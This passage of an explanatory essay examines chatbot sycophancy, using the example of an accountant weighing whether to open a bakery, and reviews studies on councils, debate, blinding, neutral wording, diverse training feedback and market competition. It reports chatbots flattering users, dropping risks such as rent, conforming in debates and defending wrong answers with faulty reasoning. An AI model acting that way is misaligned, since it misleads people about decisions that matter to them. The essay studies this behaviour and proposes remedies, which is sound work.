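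*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that someone who ignores the overlap between her own evidence and an AI's can become less accurate when the AI improves, because she counts the shared evidence twice. People can also trust an AI too little, which can partly offset this error. In data on people who answered questions with a chatbot's help, assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points even though they gave the chatbot's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

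Distrust is a weaker safeguard because people apply it unevenly. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams played with two AI advisers and often trusted the one that agreed with them. When a team had a wrong answer and one AI confirmed it, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time. When both AIs gave a wrong answer, teams that had started out right were misled more than 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1.7 per cent overall.

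This habit could cancel the benefit of a second chatbot. In the example with two kinds of question, one chatbot objects 40 per cent of the time to a user who is wrong. If she asks two, both object 25 per cent of the time and exactly one objects 30 per cent of the time. Suppose she changes her mind after 80 per cent of unopposed objections, but after only 35.5 per cent of objections that another chatbot contradicts, as the quiz teams did. She then changes her mind 32 per cent of the time with one chatbot and 31 per cent with two. The second chatbot sometimes objects when the first does not, but when it agrees with her, she is more likely to ignore the first one's objection.

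*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied larger panels. Its 348 participants predicted strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether people on a speed date would want to meet again. Each participant made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then decided. Small panels led to more accurate decisions than a single AI, but larger panels were no better than small ones. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. One dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

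The advisers were simple prediction programs, each right in exactly 70 per cent of cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Their predictions depended only on the stranger's profile, so they could not be adjusted to please the participant. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a panel that has no information about what they hope to hear, whereas a panel of chatbots usually has that information.

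### Councils, votes and debates

A model council sends one question to several models and compares or merges their answers. The simplest kind, offered by services such as TeamAI, puts the answers side by side. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a more elaborate program called LLM Council in late 2025. In it, several models answer the question and rank one another's answers without being shown which model wrote each one, and then a "chairman" model writes the final reply. Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity have since offered their own councils to paying customers.

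Councils save the user some copying and pasting, but if they pass on her question in her own words, the wording still shows every member which answer she favors. What she learns then depends on how the council merges the answers. It might, for instance, report only whether most of the three chatbots in the earlier example agree with her.

| What the user goes by | A wrong user gets approval, if chatbots are independent | If half the questions invite flattery | A right user gets approval |
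|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| The majority of three | 65% | 59% | 97% |
| Approval only if all three agree | 22% | 38% | 73% |

Taking a majority vote among chatbots gives a user who is wrong almost no protection. If the chatbots err independently, voting makes matters slightly worse, because Condorcet's theorem implies that a majority is wrong more often than a single adviser when each adviser is wrong about such users more than half the time. Voting still improves overall accuracy. If half the users are right, one chatbot is correct 65 per cent of the time, and the majority of three is correct 69 per cent of the time in the case with two kinds of question. Nearly all of the gain comes from approving users who were right anyway. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a group of chatbots as more accurate, even though the group flatters people with bad plans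 as often as a single chatbot does.

Merging the answers into one verdict also hides how close the vote was, so a user who sees only the verdict cannot adjust their confidence to match. In an example by Sasahara and colleagues, the majority verdict of 14 independent advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time, is right 94 per cent of the time, but only 84.5 per cent of the time when the vote is eight to six.

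Asking several chatbots may not even make the answer more accurate. *RAL2M* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which simple voting barely improved on the strongest single model, and others in which several weaker models with correlated errors outvoted a strong one. The doctors also outvoted a better colleague, but their errors were at least independent.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested whether letting models argue before they vote helps, as it does with rival advisers. Each team consisted of ten copies of a small model. In each of two revision rounds, every copy read the other nine copies' answers and reasoning before revising its own answer. For comparison, the copies also revised their answers without seeing the others'. The team's final answer was the most common one. The questions were school mathematics problems with unusually large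 numbers, and difficult exam questions in subjects such as physics and accounting.

| Share of questions answered correctly | One attempt by one copy | Ten copies debating | Ten copies revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
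| Ministral-3-8B, exam questions | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Teams that debated did worse than teams whose members worked alone in all six comparisons, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also required the models to process two to three times as much text. If debate had been compared only with a single attempt, it would have been credited with an improvement that came from revision. In another test, Qwen did better on the mathematics problems after reading solutions to unrelated problems than after reading other copies' work on the same problem.

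The debates also discarded correct answers. At least one copy of Ministral had the right answer to 53 per cent of the mathematics problems, but the team chose the right answer for only 20.7 per cent. On the exam questions, copies of Qwen adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5 per cent of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this sycophancy, but following the majority is sensible when the majority is right, so the rate alone does not show a fault. The teams' lower accuracy is better evidence of a fault.

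These were copies of one small model, without assigned roles, so the result may not hold for a debate between larger models from different companies. In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Juergen Dietrich (2026) had three-member panels of recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score 30 political statements. If the members' scores differed enough, they read one another's reasons and scored the statement again. Panels that mixed models then reached agreement 61 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 45 per cent for panels of a single model. Dietrich, who was testing his own system, thinks this suggests that mixed panels are more robust. But the statements had no correct scores, so the models may have reached better judgements or just conformed to one another.

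These tests measured whether models correct or mislead one another on neutral questions, with no user to please. A council could do well on them and still flatter its users. Debate could make that flattery harder to detect. If one model mentions the rent but drops it after reading two encouraging answers, the accountant won't know the rent came up unless the council also shows her the answers from before the debate.

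### Taking the leaning out of the question

The most direct remedy is to ask questions that do not hint at the desired answer. The accountant could leave out her year of misery and ask what someone with her savings should consider before opening a bakery. If no question worded this way invited flattery, three approvals would raise the chance that her plan is sound from 50 to 96 per cent. That is the best case, because neutral wording does not correct errors that the models share. Suppose one bad plan in ten depends on something that every model misjudges, such as local rents, so that each chatbot still approves it 90 per cent of the time. Three approvals would then raise the chance to 88 per cent.

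Neutral questions are hard to write. Even when a question gave no hint of an opinion, Parikh's models answered differently depending on whether it named one option or both. The choice of facts can also reveal a leaning, as when an accountant describes her bread, her savings and an empty shop on the corner, but not the price of flour.

Users sometimes reveal which side they favour and tell the model to ignore it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) found that this doesn't work reliably. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between room-mates over washing up, and set out the same facts from both parties' points of view. The model always read both accounts in full, then had to choose a side in one word. Only the labels changed, with each account appearing sometimes as "my side" and sometimes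 as "their side".

Qwen2.5-7B favoured the user's side in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 also favoured the user on average, but it favoured the other party in a minority of disputes. Labelling an account as the user's raised GPT-4.1's support for it by an average of 9.3 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. The effect is so large partly because models are often almost certain of a one-word answer.

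Telling the models to ignore who the user was, or to answer as if they did not know, reduced GPT-4.1's bias but did not remove it, and barely affected Qwen's. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party by 5.9 logits on average, so a user who adds this instruction may replace one bias with another. If she gives it to three chatbots, some may overcorrect and others may hardly change. Their disagreement would then reflect how they respond to the instruction, not what they can tell her about the bakery.

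Christian and Mazor reduced the model's bias towards the user more by blinding than by any of the instructions. They gave a fresh copy of the model the same two accounts, labelled with random letters such as "Person D" and "Person Q", and showed its verdict to the original model, which usually followed it. Some bias remained because the models followed the blinded verdict more often when it favoured the user. GPT-4.1 followed it 83 per cent of the time when it favoured the user and 76 per cent when it did not.

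Christian and Mazor interpret this difference as knowing sycophancy. A simpler explanation is that the original model still sees which side is the user's, so the bias the blinding was meant to remove can affect how it weighs the verdict. In either case, the user does better to read the blinded verdict herself than to let the first chatbot interpret it. She also does better to write the blinded version herself, because the two models rarely asked for a blinded verdict on their own in these disputes, and when they did, they often left out necessary information.

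The accountant can do this by hand. She opens a new conversation, turns off any feature that lets the chatbot remember her, and describes the plan as one of two that strangers are considering. This is harder in a quarrel, because the user also has to write the other person's account. In the experiment, the researchers made sure that both accounts contained the same facts. A woman who is angry with her sister may not manage that. If she doesn't, the chatbot will be judging a one-sided case, even though it favours neither sister.

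If she wants to discuss her own situation, she can ask the neutral question first and reveal her view afterwards. The order matters because a model cannot disregard her view on request once it has processed it. The first answer also gives her something to compare the later ones with. If the chatbot lists the rent as the main risk, then plays it down once she says how much she wants to leave, she knows the change did not come from new evidence. This works even with a chatbot that flatters heavily, as long as she keeps the first answer and rereads it.

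Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers is less dependable. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, it usually reduced agreement with a wrong suggestion. On questions it had first answered correctly, Qwen2.5 gave in 38 per cent of the time without reasoning and 8 per cent with it, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 8 to 17 per cent. When models gave in, some supported the user's answer with faulty calculations or one-sided arguments. The reasoning was about as long, complex and positive in tone as it was without the suggestion, so a reader would have trouble telling from the style that anything was wrong.

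### Adding a person

All of these remedies leave the accountant with advisers that learned from similar text and tend to make the same mistakes. A person may make different ones, and so can be a better fourth adviser than another chatbot even if he is no more honest or better informed. Suppose that in the example with two kinds of question, three chatbots have agreed with her and she asks a friend. Like them, he agrees with a wrong user 60 per cent of the time, but he is no more likely to do so on the questions where chatbots tend to. His agreement raises the chance that she is right from 66 to 74 per cent, while a fourth chatbot's would leave it at 66.

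The best evidence that people and models complement each other comes from medicine. Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Groups that included both doctors and models were more accurate than individual doctors or models and than groups made up of only one or the other. The researchers attribute this to doctors and models making different kinds of errors, so that one often supplies a diagnosis the other has missed.

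This result is about accuracy, though, in cases that had a known answer and no patient hoping for good news. A computer combined the diagnoses, so nobody could pick the adviser they liked best. An accountant who consults a friend and two chatbots has to combine their advice herself, and the quiz teams show how easily she could side with whichever one agrees with her.

The friend also needs to form his own view before he hears the chatbots' answers, just as a second pathologist should not see the first report. If she forwards him two enthusiastic answers and asks what he thinks, he may treat them as two expert opinions in favour. She could instead send him the neutral question she gave the chatbots. He probably knows what she is hoping for, but he may also know something the chatbots cannot find out, such as how she coped the last time she had to get up at four every morning.

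### What each remedy restores

| Remedy | What it restores | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Asking more chatbots in the same words | More chances to hear an objection | The same leaning in every answer, and the user's habit of trusting whichever chatbot agrees |
| A council that votes or debates | Some protection against one model's random mistakes | Flattery common to most members, and the loss of lone objections |
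| Neutral wording | Answers that do not follow the user's stated opinion | Hints in the facts she selects, and errors the models share |
| Blinding, in a new conversation | The standard the model would apply to a stranger | Her own account of the facts, and errors the models share |
| Asking first and revealing a view later | An untilted answer to compare with later ones | Flattery in the rest of the conversation |
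| Adding a person | Mistakes and knowledge that differ from the models' | His wish to please her, and anything that he and the models both get wrong |

Neutral wording and blinding work best when combined with a human adviser, because they remove the common cause and the person adds a source of error that the models do not share. Nobody has yet tested this combination by giving several chatbots and a human adviser the same blinded question and counting how often they all approve a bad plan.

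Blinding also has a drawback that could not appear in the disputes between strangers. How much the accountant wants to leave her job could bias the answer, but it is also relevant to the decision, because the same bakery could be a good choice for someone who has dreamed of it for years and a poor one for someone who is merely tired of accounting. She can ask a blinded chatbot whether the bakery is likely to cover its rent, but she has to say what she wants if she asks whether it would be worth the risk to her.

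## Training chatbots on different sources of feedback

The accountant can blind her question, but only the companies that train her two chatbots can change what that training rewards. The second chatbot is a real check on the first only if its training lacks whatever caused the first one's mistake.

| What differs between the two chatbots | Shared error this could remove | Shared error that could remain |
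|---|---|---|
| The people who rate answers | One group's tastes and blind spots | Anything both groups like, including agreement |
| The question put to raters | Comfort rewarded as if it were good advice | Mistakes that raters cannot see |
| Written principles | A rule that favours support or evasion | Flattery learned from human ratings |
| The AI judge or its instructions | One judge's false beliefs and favourite style | Beliefs and tastes common to all judges |
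| The base model | Gaps and falsehoods in one company's training text | Flattery learned in post-training, and questions that are hard for every model |

The wording of the raters' question could matter a good deal. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. They chose the flattering one 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that asks people which chatbot they would like to keep talking to may therefore reward flattery that it would not reward if it asked which was most useful. This is an inference from the reasons people gave, since everyone in the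 experiment made the same kind of choice.

Changing an AI judge's instructions has a small but consistent effect on how much a chatbot flatters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery. For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model under a judge instructed to reward it and another under a judge instructed to reward its opposite. The first group wrongly agreed on 39.9 per cent of test messages and the second on 36.9 per cent, compared with 37.9 per cent under a neutral judge. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, with the largest gap, 6 percentage points, for supportiveness. When values were drawn at random, the gap went in both directions. A rival company that gave its judge the opposite instructions would thus have a slightly less flattering chatbot, but it would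 still flatter in more than a third of cases.

A different base model mainly helps with errors of knowledge and reasoning. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges trained from the same base model, differing only in their random seed, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Judges built on different models averaged 0.24. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), four different Claude models read the same transcript and all misread a teammate 7.5 per cent of the time. Copies of Opus all did so 9 per cent of the time, although Opus was more accurate than the mixed group. Mixing models removed the errors peculiar to one model but not those caused by the difficulty of the case. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* also found that, among 38 models, the more differently two models seemed to produce their answers, the fewer failures they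 shared, even after allowing for their accuracy.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Many proposals for varied feedback aim for pluralism, meaning AI that represents people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. (The Overton window is the range of views the public finds acceptable.) An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects whichever perspective someone asks it to take. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

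Suppose 60 per cent of people in the accountant's town would tell someone with five months' savings to wait before opening a bakery, 30 per cent would tell her to go ahead and 10 per cent to drop the idea.

| Kind of pluralism | How the chatbot answers |
|---|---|
| Overton | One reply sets out the case for waiting, for going ahead and for dropping the idea |
| Steerable | Told to put security first, it says to wait; told to put independence first, it says to go ahead |
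| Distributional | Over 100 separate conversations, it says to wait about 60 times, to go ahead 30 times and to drop the idea 10 times |

Of the three, the Overton reply helps the accountant most, because it includes the objections regardless of what she hopes to hear. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for advice but warn that a poorly chosen Overton window can give weak views the same standing as strong ones. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to train a single small model to answer in this way, without other models to supply the perspectives.

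A distributional chatbot would vary the advice that a town receives, but each user would hear an opinion chosen at random. If she asked two such chatbots and they chose independently, both would tell her to go ahead only 9 per cent of the time. Post-training seems to reduce this kind of variety. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion surveys with those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany, using a distance that is zero when a model gives each answer as often as people do. For Google's Gemma, the distance from American answers rose from 0.36 before post-training to 0.52 after, and it also rose in all their other comparisons on these surveys.

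Steerability can become flattery because a user steers a chatbot whenever she describes herself. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation to one user's values as a form of steerable pluralism. This is harmless if the chatbot learns how much risk the accountant can bear, which only she can decide, but it becomes flattery if the chatbot also adopts her belief that the rent will be manageable. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, user profiles made models more agreeable but had little effect when they described someone else, so the models were apparently using information about the user to agree with her.

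In principle, steering doesn't have to do this. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) stresses that a steered model should adopt a perspective rather than copy its surface. An adviser who really valued independence would still ask about the rent, because a baker who can't pay it will soon lose her independence.

### Earlier attempts to widen the feedback

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records how different people judge the same models. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries described what they wanted from AI and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

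In the American sample, even the most popular model was the participant's favourite only 45 per cent of the time when it was among those shown. When the researchers simulated letting only men choose a model for everyone, other people tended to get one they liked less. Participants' stated preferences were only weakly related to how they later judged the answers, although Kirk and colleagues think the design of the task may partly explain this. All the participants spoke English, and most were Western.

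Huang, Liao and colleagues varied the written principles instead in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The voters fell into two groups with different opinions. Each proposal's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. A rule with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other scored 0.72, just under the cut-off of 0.723. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares does protect a group that strongly dissents, but it also favours whatever both groups like, which could include a supportive tone.

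Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two sets overlapped, but the public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did equally well in mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer.

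The experiment did not measure flattery, and both models had learned from the same human ratings of helpfulness. Huang and colleagues also had no direct test of whether a model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow any specific principle.

### The Community Alignment dataset

A company can recruit raters from all over the world and still learn little about how they differ if it shows them only similar answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples that matched each country's population. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from a Llama model, and the researchers had edited the other three to express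 different values.

The analysis used two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression", which stresses personal autonomy. People in every country were spread widely over both. When the 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive region, which contained only 41 per cent of people's scores. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some shifted towards the opposite values in Hindi.

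This comparison probably exaggerates how much more varied people are. The main analysis left out every case in which someone preferred Llama's ordinary answer. Each person's position is also estimated from about 14 choices, so part of the spread is chance. The models' shared lean still matters for the accountant, who is weighing security against autonomy. Two chatbots that favour autonomy might both encourage her to leave, even if she gave no hint of what she wanted.

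The usual way of collecting preference data hides the minority's wishes. The company draws several candidate answers independently from one or more models and asks a rater to pick the best. Suppose a model gives a security-minded answer 4 per cent of the time. The chance that four draws include at least one is

1 − 0.96⁴ = 0.15

Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four ordinary samples included a traditional answer 15 per cent of the time and a survival-minded one 30 per cent of the time. In the other 85 per cent of cases, a rater who wants a traditional answer can't choose one, and the data record her as preferring one of the answers she was shown. Recruiting more raters like her would not help, because they would have the same answers to choose from.

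The proposed remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. A simple prompt does this by asking one model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values. With this prompt, the share of sets that included a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and the share that included a survival-minded answer rose to 53 per cent.

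Zhang and colleagues trained Llama models towards each end of the two scales to see whether the change made preferences easier to learn. Models trained on ordinary samples, even answers from 21 models in PRISM, expressed the desired value better than the originals only about half the time, as expected by chance. With negatively correlated samples from a single model, the figure rose to between 70 and 90 per cent. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the test shows that a model can learn the preference from such data, but it did not measure whether people would like what the model learned.

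Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can study how they disagree. Annotators explained their choice in 44 per cent of comparisons.

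Because the method needs only a prompt, users can try it themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the claim that only changes in training can make models' open-ended answers more varied, and the effect of this prompt supports them on values. The accountant could ask one chatbot for four answers that reflect different values and would probably get at least one cautious answer, though it might still leave out the rent.

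### Training models to fail on different questions

Other researchers train models as a group and reward them for making up for one another's mistakes. In *CORE*, Mishra, Aubakirov and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models on mathematics and science problems. Each model first tries a problem alone. If only one succeeds, the other tries again with its partner's working, minus the final answer, as a hint, and earns a bonus if it gets the problem right. The models also earn rewards for reasoning in different ways.

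The table compares a pair trained this way, Phi-4-mini and Ministral-3-3B, with the same two models trained separately by an earlier method. Each model had two attempts at every problem. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, show how often Ministral solved a problem that Phi, the better of the two, failed.

| Test | Both fail, trained separately | Both fail, trained together | Ministral rescues Phi, trained separately | Ministral rescues Phi, trained together |
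|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 14.5% | 3.3% | 7% | 63% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 22.3% | 7.9% | 15% | 21% |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 39.8% | 20.4% | 6% | 13% |
| GPQA (science) | 44.7% | 22.7% | 10% | 8% |

Joint failures fell by about half or more on every test. On school arithmetic, one model also became much more likely to succeed when the other failed. On the other tests, most of the gain came from each model getting better on its own, and when Phi failed, Ministral still usually failed too. On the science test, one model succeeded slightly less often when the other failed, but the test had only 90 questions, so this may be chance. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that hints can pass on a partner's brittle shortcuts, which would make the two models more alike.

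These scores count a problem as solved if either model gets it right, but a user who doesn't know the answer has to choose between the two models' answers. A majority vote of three models trained this way solved 81.2 per cent of the contest problems, compared with 78.5 per cent for the best single model.

Rival companies are unlikely to train their chatbots side by side. *Compositional RL* (2026) describes a method that might suit them better, because it trains one model on the results it achieves with fixed partners. A harder problem is that these methods need a known answer, which a bakery plan lacks. *Co-RL* (2026) trains a varied group of models without supervision. But an unsupervised method that treated the models' agreement as a sign of truth would also reward any flattery they share.

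### Different values with the same mistake

The main objection to varied feedback is that people who disagree about how to live may all like being told they are right. Suppose one chatbot learned from raters who prize independence and another from raters who prize family. The first tells the accountant that life is short and she should follow her own plan. The second tells her that a bakery would be a fine thing to leave to her children. Both chatbots encourage her, and neither mentions the rent. Two chatbots with the same values would help her more if one could tell her what it costs to rent a shop on her street.

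Raters with varied values do help when some of those values conflict with the user's leaning. Raters who put security first would probably mark down an answer that told her to resign tomorrow. But she benefits only if the company keeps their view distinct, either in a separate model or in an Overton reply. Pooling all the ratings teaches the reward model a compromise between the groups, and personalising the chatbot gives her the views of the group that already thinks as she does.

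Some raters favour agreement more than others. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that people in collectivist and individualist cultures may differ in how much they like flattery, though it offers no measurements of its own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Community Alignment's raters barely favoured agreeable answers overall, and preferred the less agreeable answer by 7.7 percentage points when users made unsupported claims about themselves.

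It is too early to credit the raters' diversity for this, because the dataset also differs from the others in its prompts, instructions and method of generating answers. The two answers were equally agreeable in 70 per cent of its comparisons, compared with 40 per cent in HH-RLHF, perhaps because the sampling method varies the answers' values more than how agreeable they are. Three of the researchers had helped to create Community Alignment.

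One reply to the objection is to use expert raters. Someone who has negotiated shop leases would notice that an encouraging answer had left out the rent. Ignorance seems to be part of the problem, since Sharma and colleagues' raters did worse on harder misconceptions. But an expert could still knowingly choose the kinder answer. Experts can also share a bias, like the urologists who recommended surgery so often.

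Third-party raters might reward agreement less than users do, because the chatbot is agreeing with someone else. Among Chatbot Arena's voters, who rate answers to their own questions, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. Among HH-RLHF's workers, who only imagined being the user, it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose. Higher stakes may make outsiders more careful and users keener on reassurance, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to be sure.

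Outsiders can also mistake agreement for warmth. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who read chatbots' conversations about personal and moral topics tended to see more empathy where they saw more uncritical agreement. Ratings from three language models followed the same pattern, so replacing the outsiders with AI judges would not solve the problem.

Companies could avoid relying on raters' tastes altogether by rewarding advice according to how it turned out. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) sets out to compare four versions of an assistant, from objective to heavily sycophantic, by users' opinions of them and how well users complete their tasks. Measuring results would be slow for decisions like the accountant's. Suppose half of new bakeries survive three years when their owners get frank advice and 45 per cent when they get flattering advice. A company would need about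 1,600 would-be bakers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to assign the advice at random, because people who seek frank advice may already be more careful.

Some parts of the advice are much quicker to check. If a chatbot predicts that the bakery will sell 60 loaves by nine, the accountant can count the loaves sold in her first week. A reward based on that count would not depend on what she had hoped to hear.

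## Whether competition keeps advice diverse

Better feedback costs money, so a company is more likely to pay for it if better advice wins customers. Competition could also help users without improving any single chatbot. If the companies have different interests, their biases might offset one another, as those of the mayor's director and treasurer did.

### When rivals' biases cancel

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, asked when several companies that don't put the user first can together serve her as well as one that does. In one example, a doctor consults chatbots sponsored by drug manufacturers, which want patients to recover but also want to sell their own drugs. Because each drug has one manufacturer, the sales interests cancel out across the market, and the average of the manufacturers' interests is the same as the doctor's.

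Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to company i, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state of the facts

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Some weighted average of the companies' interests must therefore match the user's to within ε, apart from a constant. The user doesn't need to know the weights. Suppose she compares the chatbots and relies on the one that helps her most. Then, once no company can gain by changing only its own chatbot, she is at most 2ε worse off than she would be with a perfectly aligned chatbot.

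Suppose a landlords' association funds one chatbot and the accountant's employer funds another. If the accountant opens a bakery, the landlords gain 0.3 and her employer loses 0.3.

| Value to | She opens and succeeds | She opens and fails | She stays in her job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accountant | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The landlords | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The employer | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Average of landlords and employer | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

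The average matches her interests exactly, so ε is zero. Suppose the bakery has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding and both chatbots can tell whether it will. Without a rival, the landlords would do best with a chatbot that recommends opening whenever the bakery would succeed and two-thirds of the time when it would fail. When it recommended opening, the bakery would have a 50 per cent chance of success, just enough for her to follow the advice. She would get 0.5 on average, the same as if she had stayed in her job without asking anyone.

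The employer would average only 0.26 from this, but 0.46 if she always knew the truth. It can therefore gain by offering her an honest chatbot, which she would prefer. Her average then rises to 0.58, the most any adviser could give her.

If both companies depend on her approval instead, they share a bias towards opening the bakery, because she hopes to open it. Each gains 0.3 if she does, as the landlords did. No set of weights can cancel a bias that both companies share. The smallest possible ε is 0.15, and the guarantee falls to 0.28, which is worse than she could do without advice. Neither company has a reason to be more honest, because each gets 0.74 on average from the misleading policy and 0.70 from telling the truth. In Krishna and Morgan's model, two experts with the same bias were likewise no more useful than one alone.

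The condition can also hold if every company tries to serve the user but makes its own random errors. According to a formula in the same work, if there are two possible actions and two possible states of the facts, 254 independently trained chatbots would be enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. The formula gives a conservative estimate, so fewer might be enough. However, adding chatbots would not remove a bias towards approval that they all share.

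Collina and colleagues tested the condition on American opinion surveys that nine language models had also answered. A weighted mixture of the models matched a person's answers better than any single model did. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because they measured the average error, while the condition limits the largest one, and because the models answered the surveys without a user to please.

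Opposed interests are not enough if each company designs its chatbot as if the user had no other adviser. In another of their examples, a judge thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a defendant is guilty. The prosecutor tells her nothing useful, since she would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones, which keeps his claim just credible enough for her to acquit. She therefore acquits half of the guilty even after hearing both lawyers. If each lawyer had planned for the other, she would have reached the right verdict every time.

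The theory also assumes that the user knows how each chatbot behaves and draws the correct conclusions from what it tells her. The accountant would have to know how often each chatbot had misled people like her, which few users could find out. The companies in the theory care what she does, not whether she chooses their product. Real companies earn money when users choose their product, which would reward honesty if users could recognise good advice and preferred it to agreement.

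### When customers like to be confirmed

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, examined what happens if they don't. In their model, readers like news that fits their beliefs but also dislike heavy slanting. Let φ be the weight readers give to confirmation and χ the weight they give to avoiding slant. A newspaper that is the only one in the market then reports

(φ × what readers believe + χ × what the data show)/(φ + χ)

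Suppose bakery news had its own market, the data pointed to sales of 60 loaves, and readers expected 80. If readers cared equally about matching the data and matching their expectations, a single newspaper would report 70. If a second newspaper opened, both would report 70 and the price would fall. The formula is the same as in the toy model of flattery, with the strength of agreement equal to φ/(φ + χ). That strength depends on readers' tastes and doesn't change with the number of newspapers.

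When readers disagree, competition can make each newspaper more slanted. Suppose their expectations are spread evenly between 40 and 80 loaves. A single newspaper aims at the middle and reports 60. Two newspapers move apart because they can charge more when readers see them as less interchangeable. They slant towards 30 and 90, beyond what even the most extreme readers expect, and report 45 and 75.

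A reader who buys both newspapers can still recover the facts, because the papers slant by leaving things out. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine two articles about a rise in unemployment from 6.1 to 6.3 per cent. The gloomy one gives the new level but not the old, and the cheerful one mentions only the small increase, so someone who reads both can work out both rates. They conclude that differences among readers improve accuracy more than competition does.

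The result about shared beliefs applies to chatbots better than this remedy does. A newspaper prints the same article for everyone, so it has to choose which readers to please. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so one company can encourage both the optimist and the pessimist. When the accountant asks a second company's chatbot, she is like a reader who buys two newspapers that both cater to her beliefs. She could recreate the opposing newspapers by asking one chatbot twice in separate conversations, first as someone eager to open a bakery and then as someone eager to stay in her job. If flattery made the chatbot omit different facts each time, the two answers together would contain more than either alone, though they would still lack any fact the chatbot didn't know.

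### Whether users reward flattery

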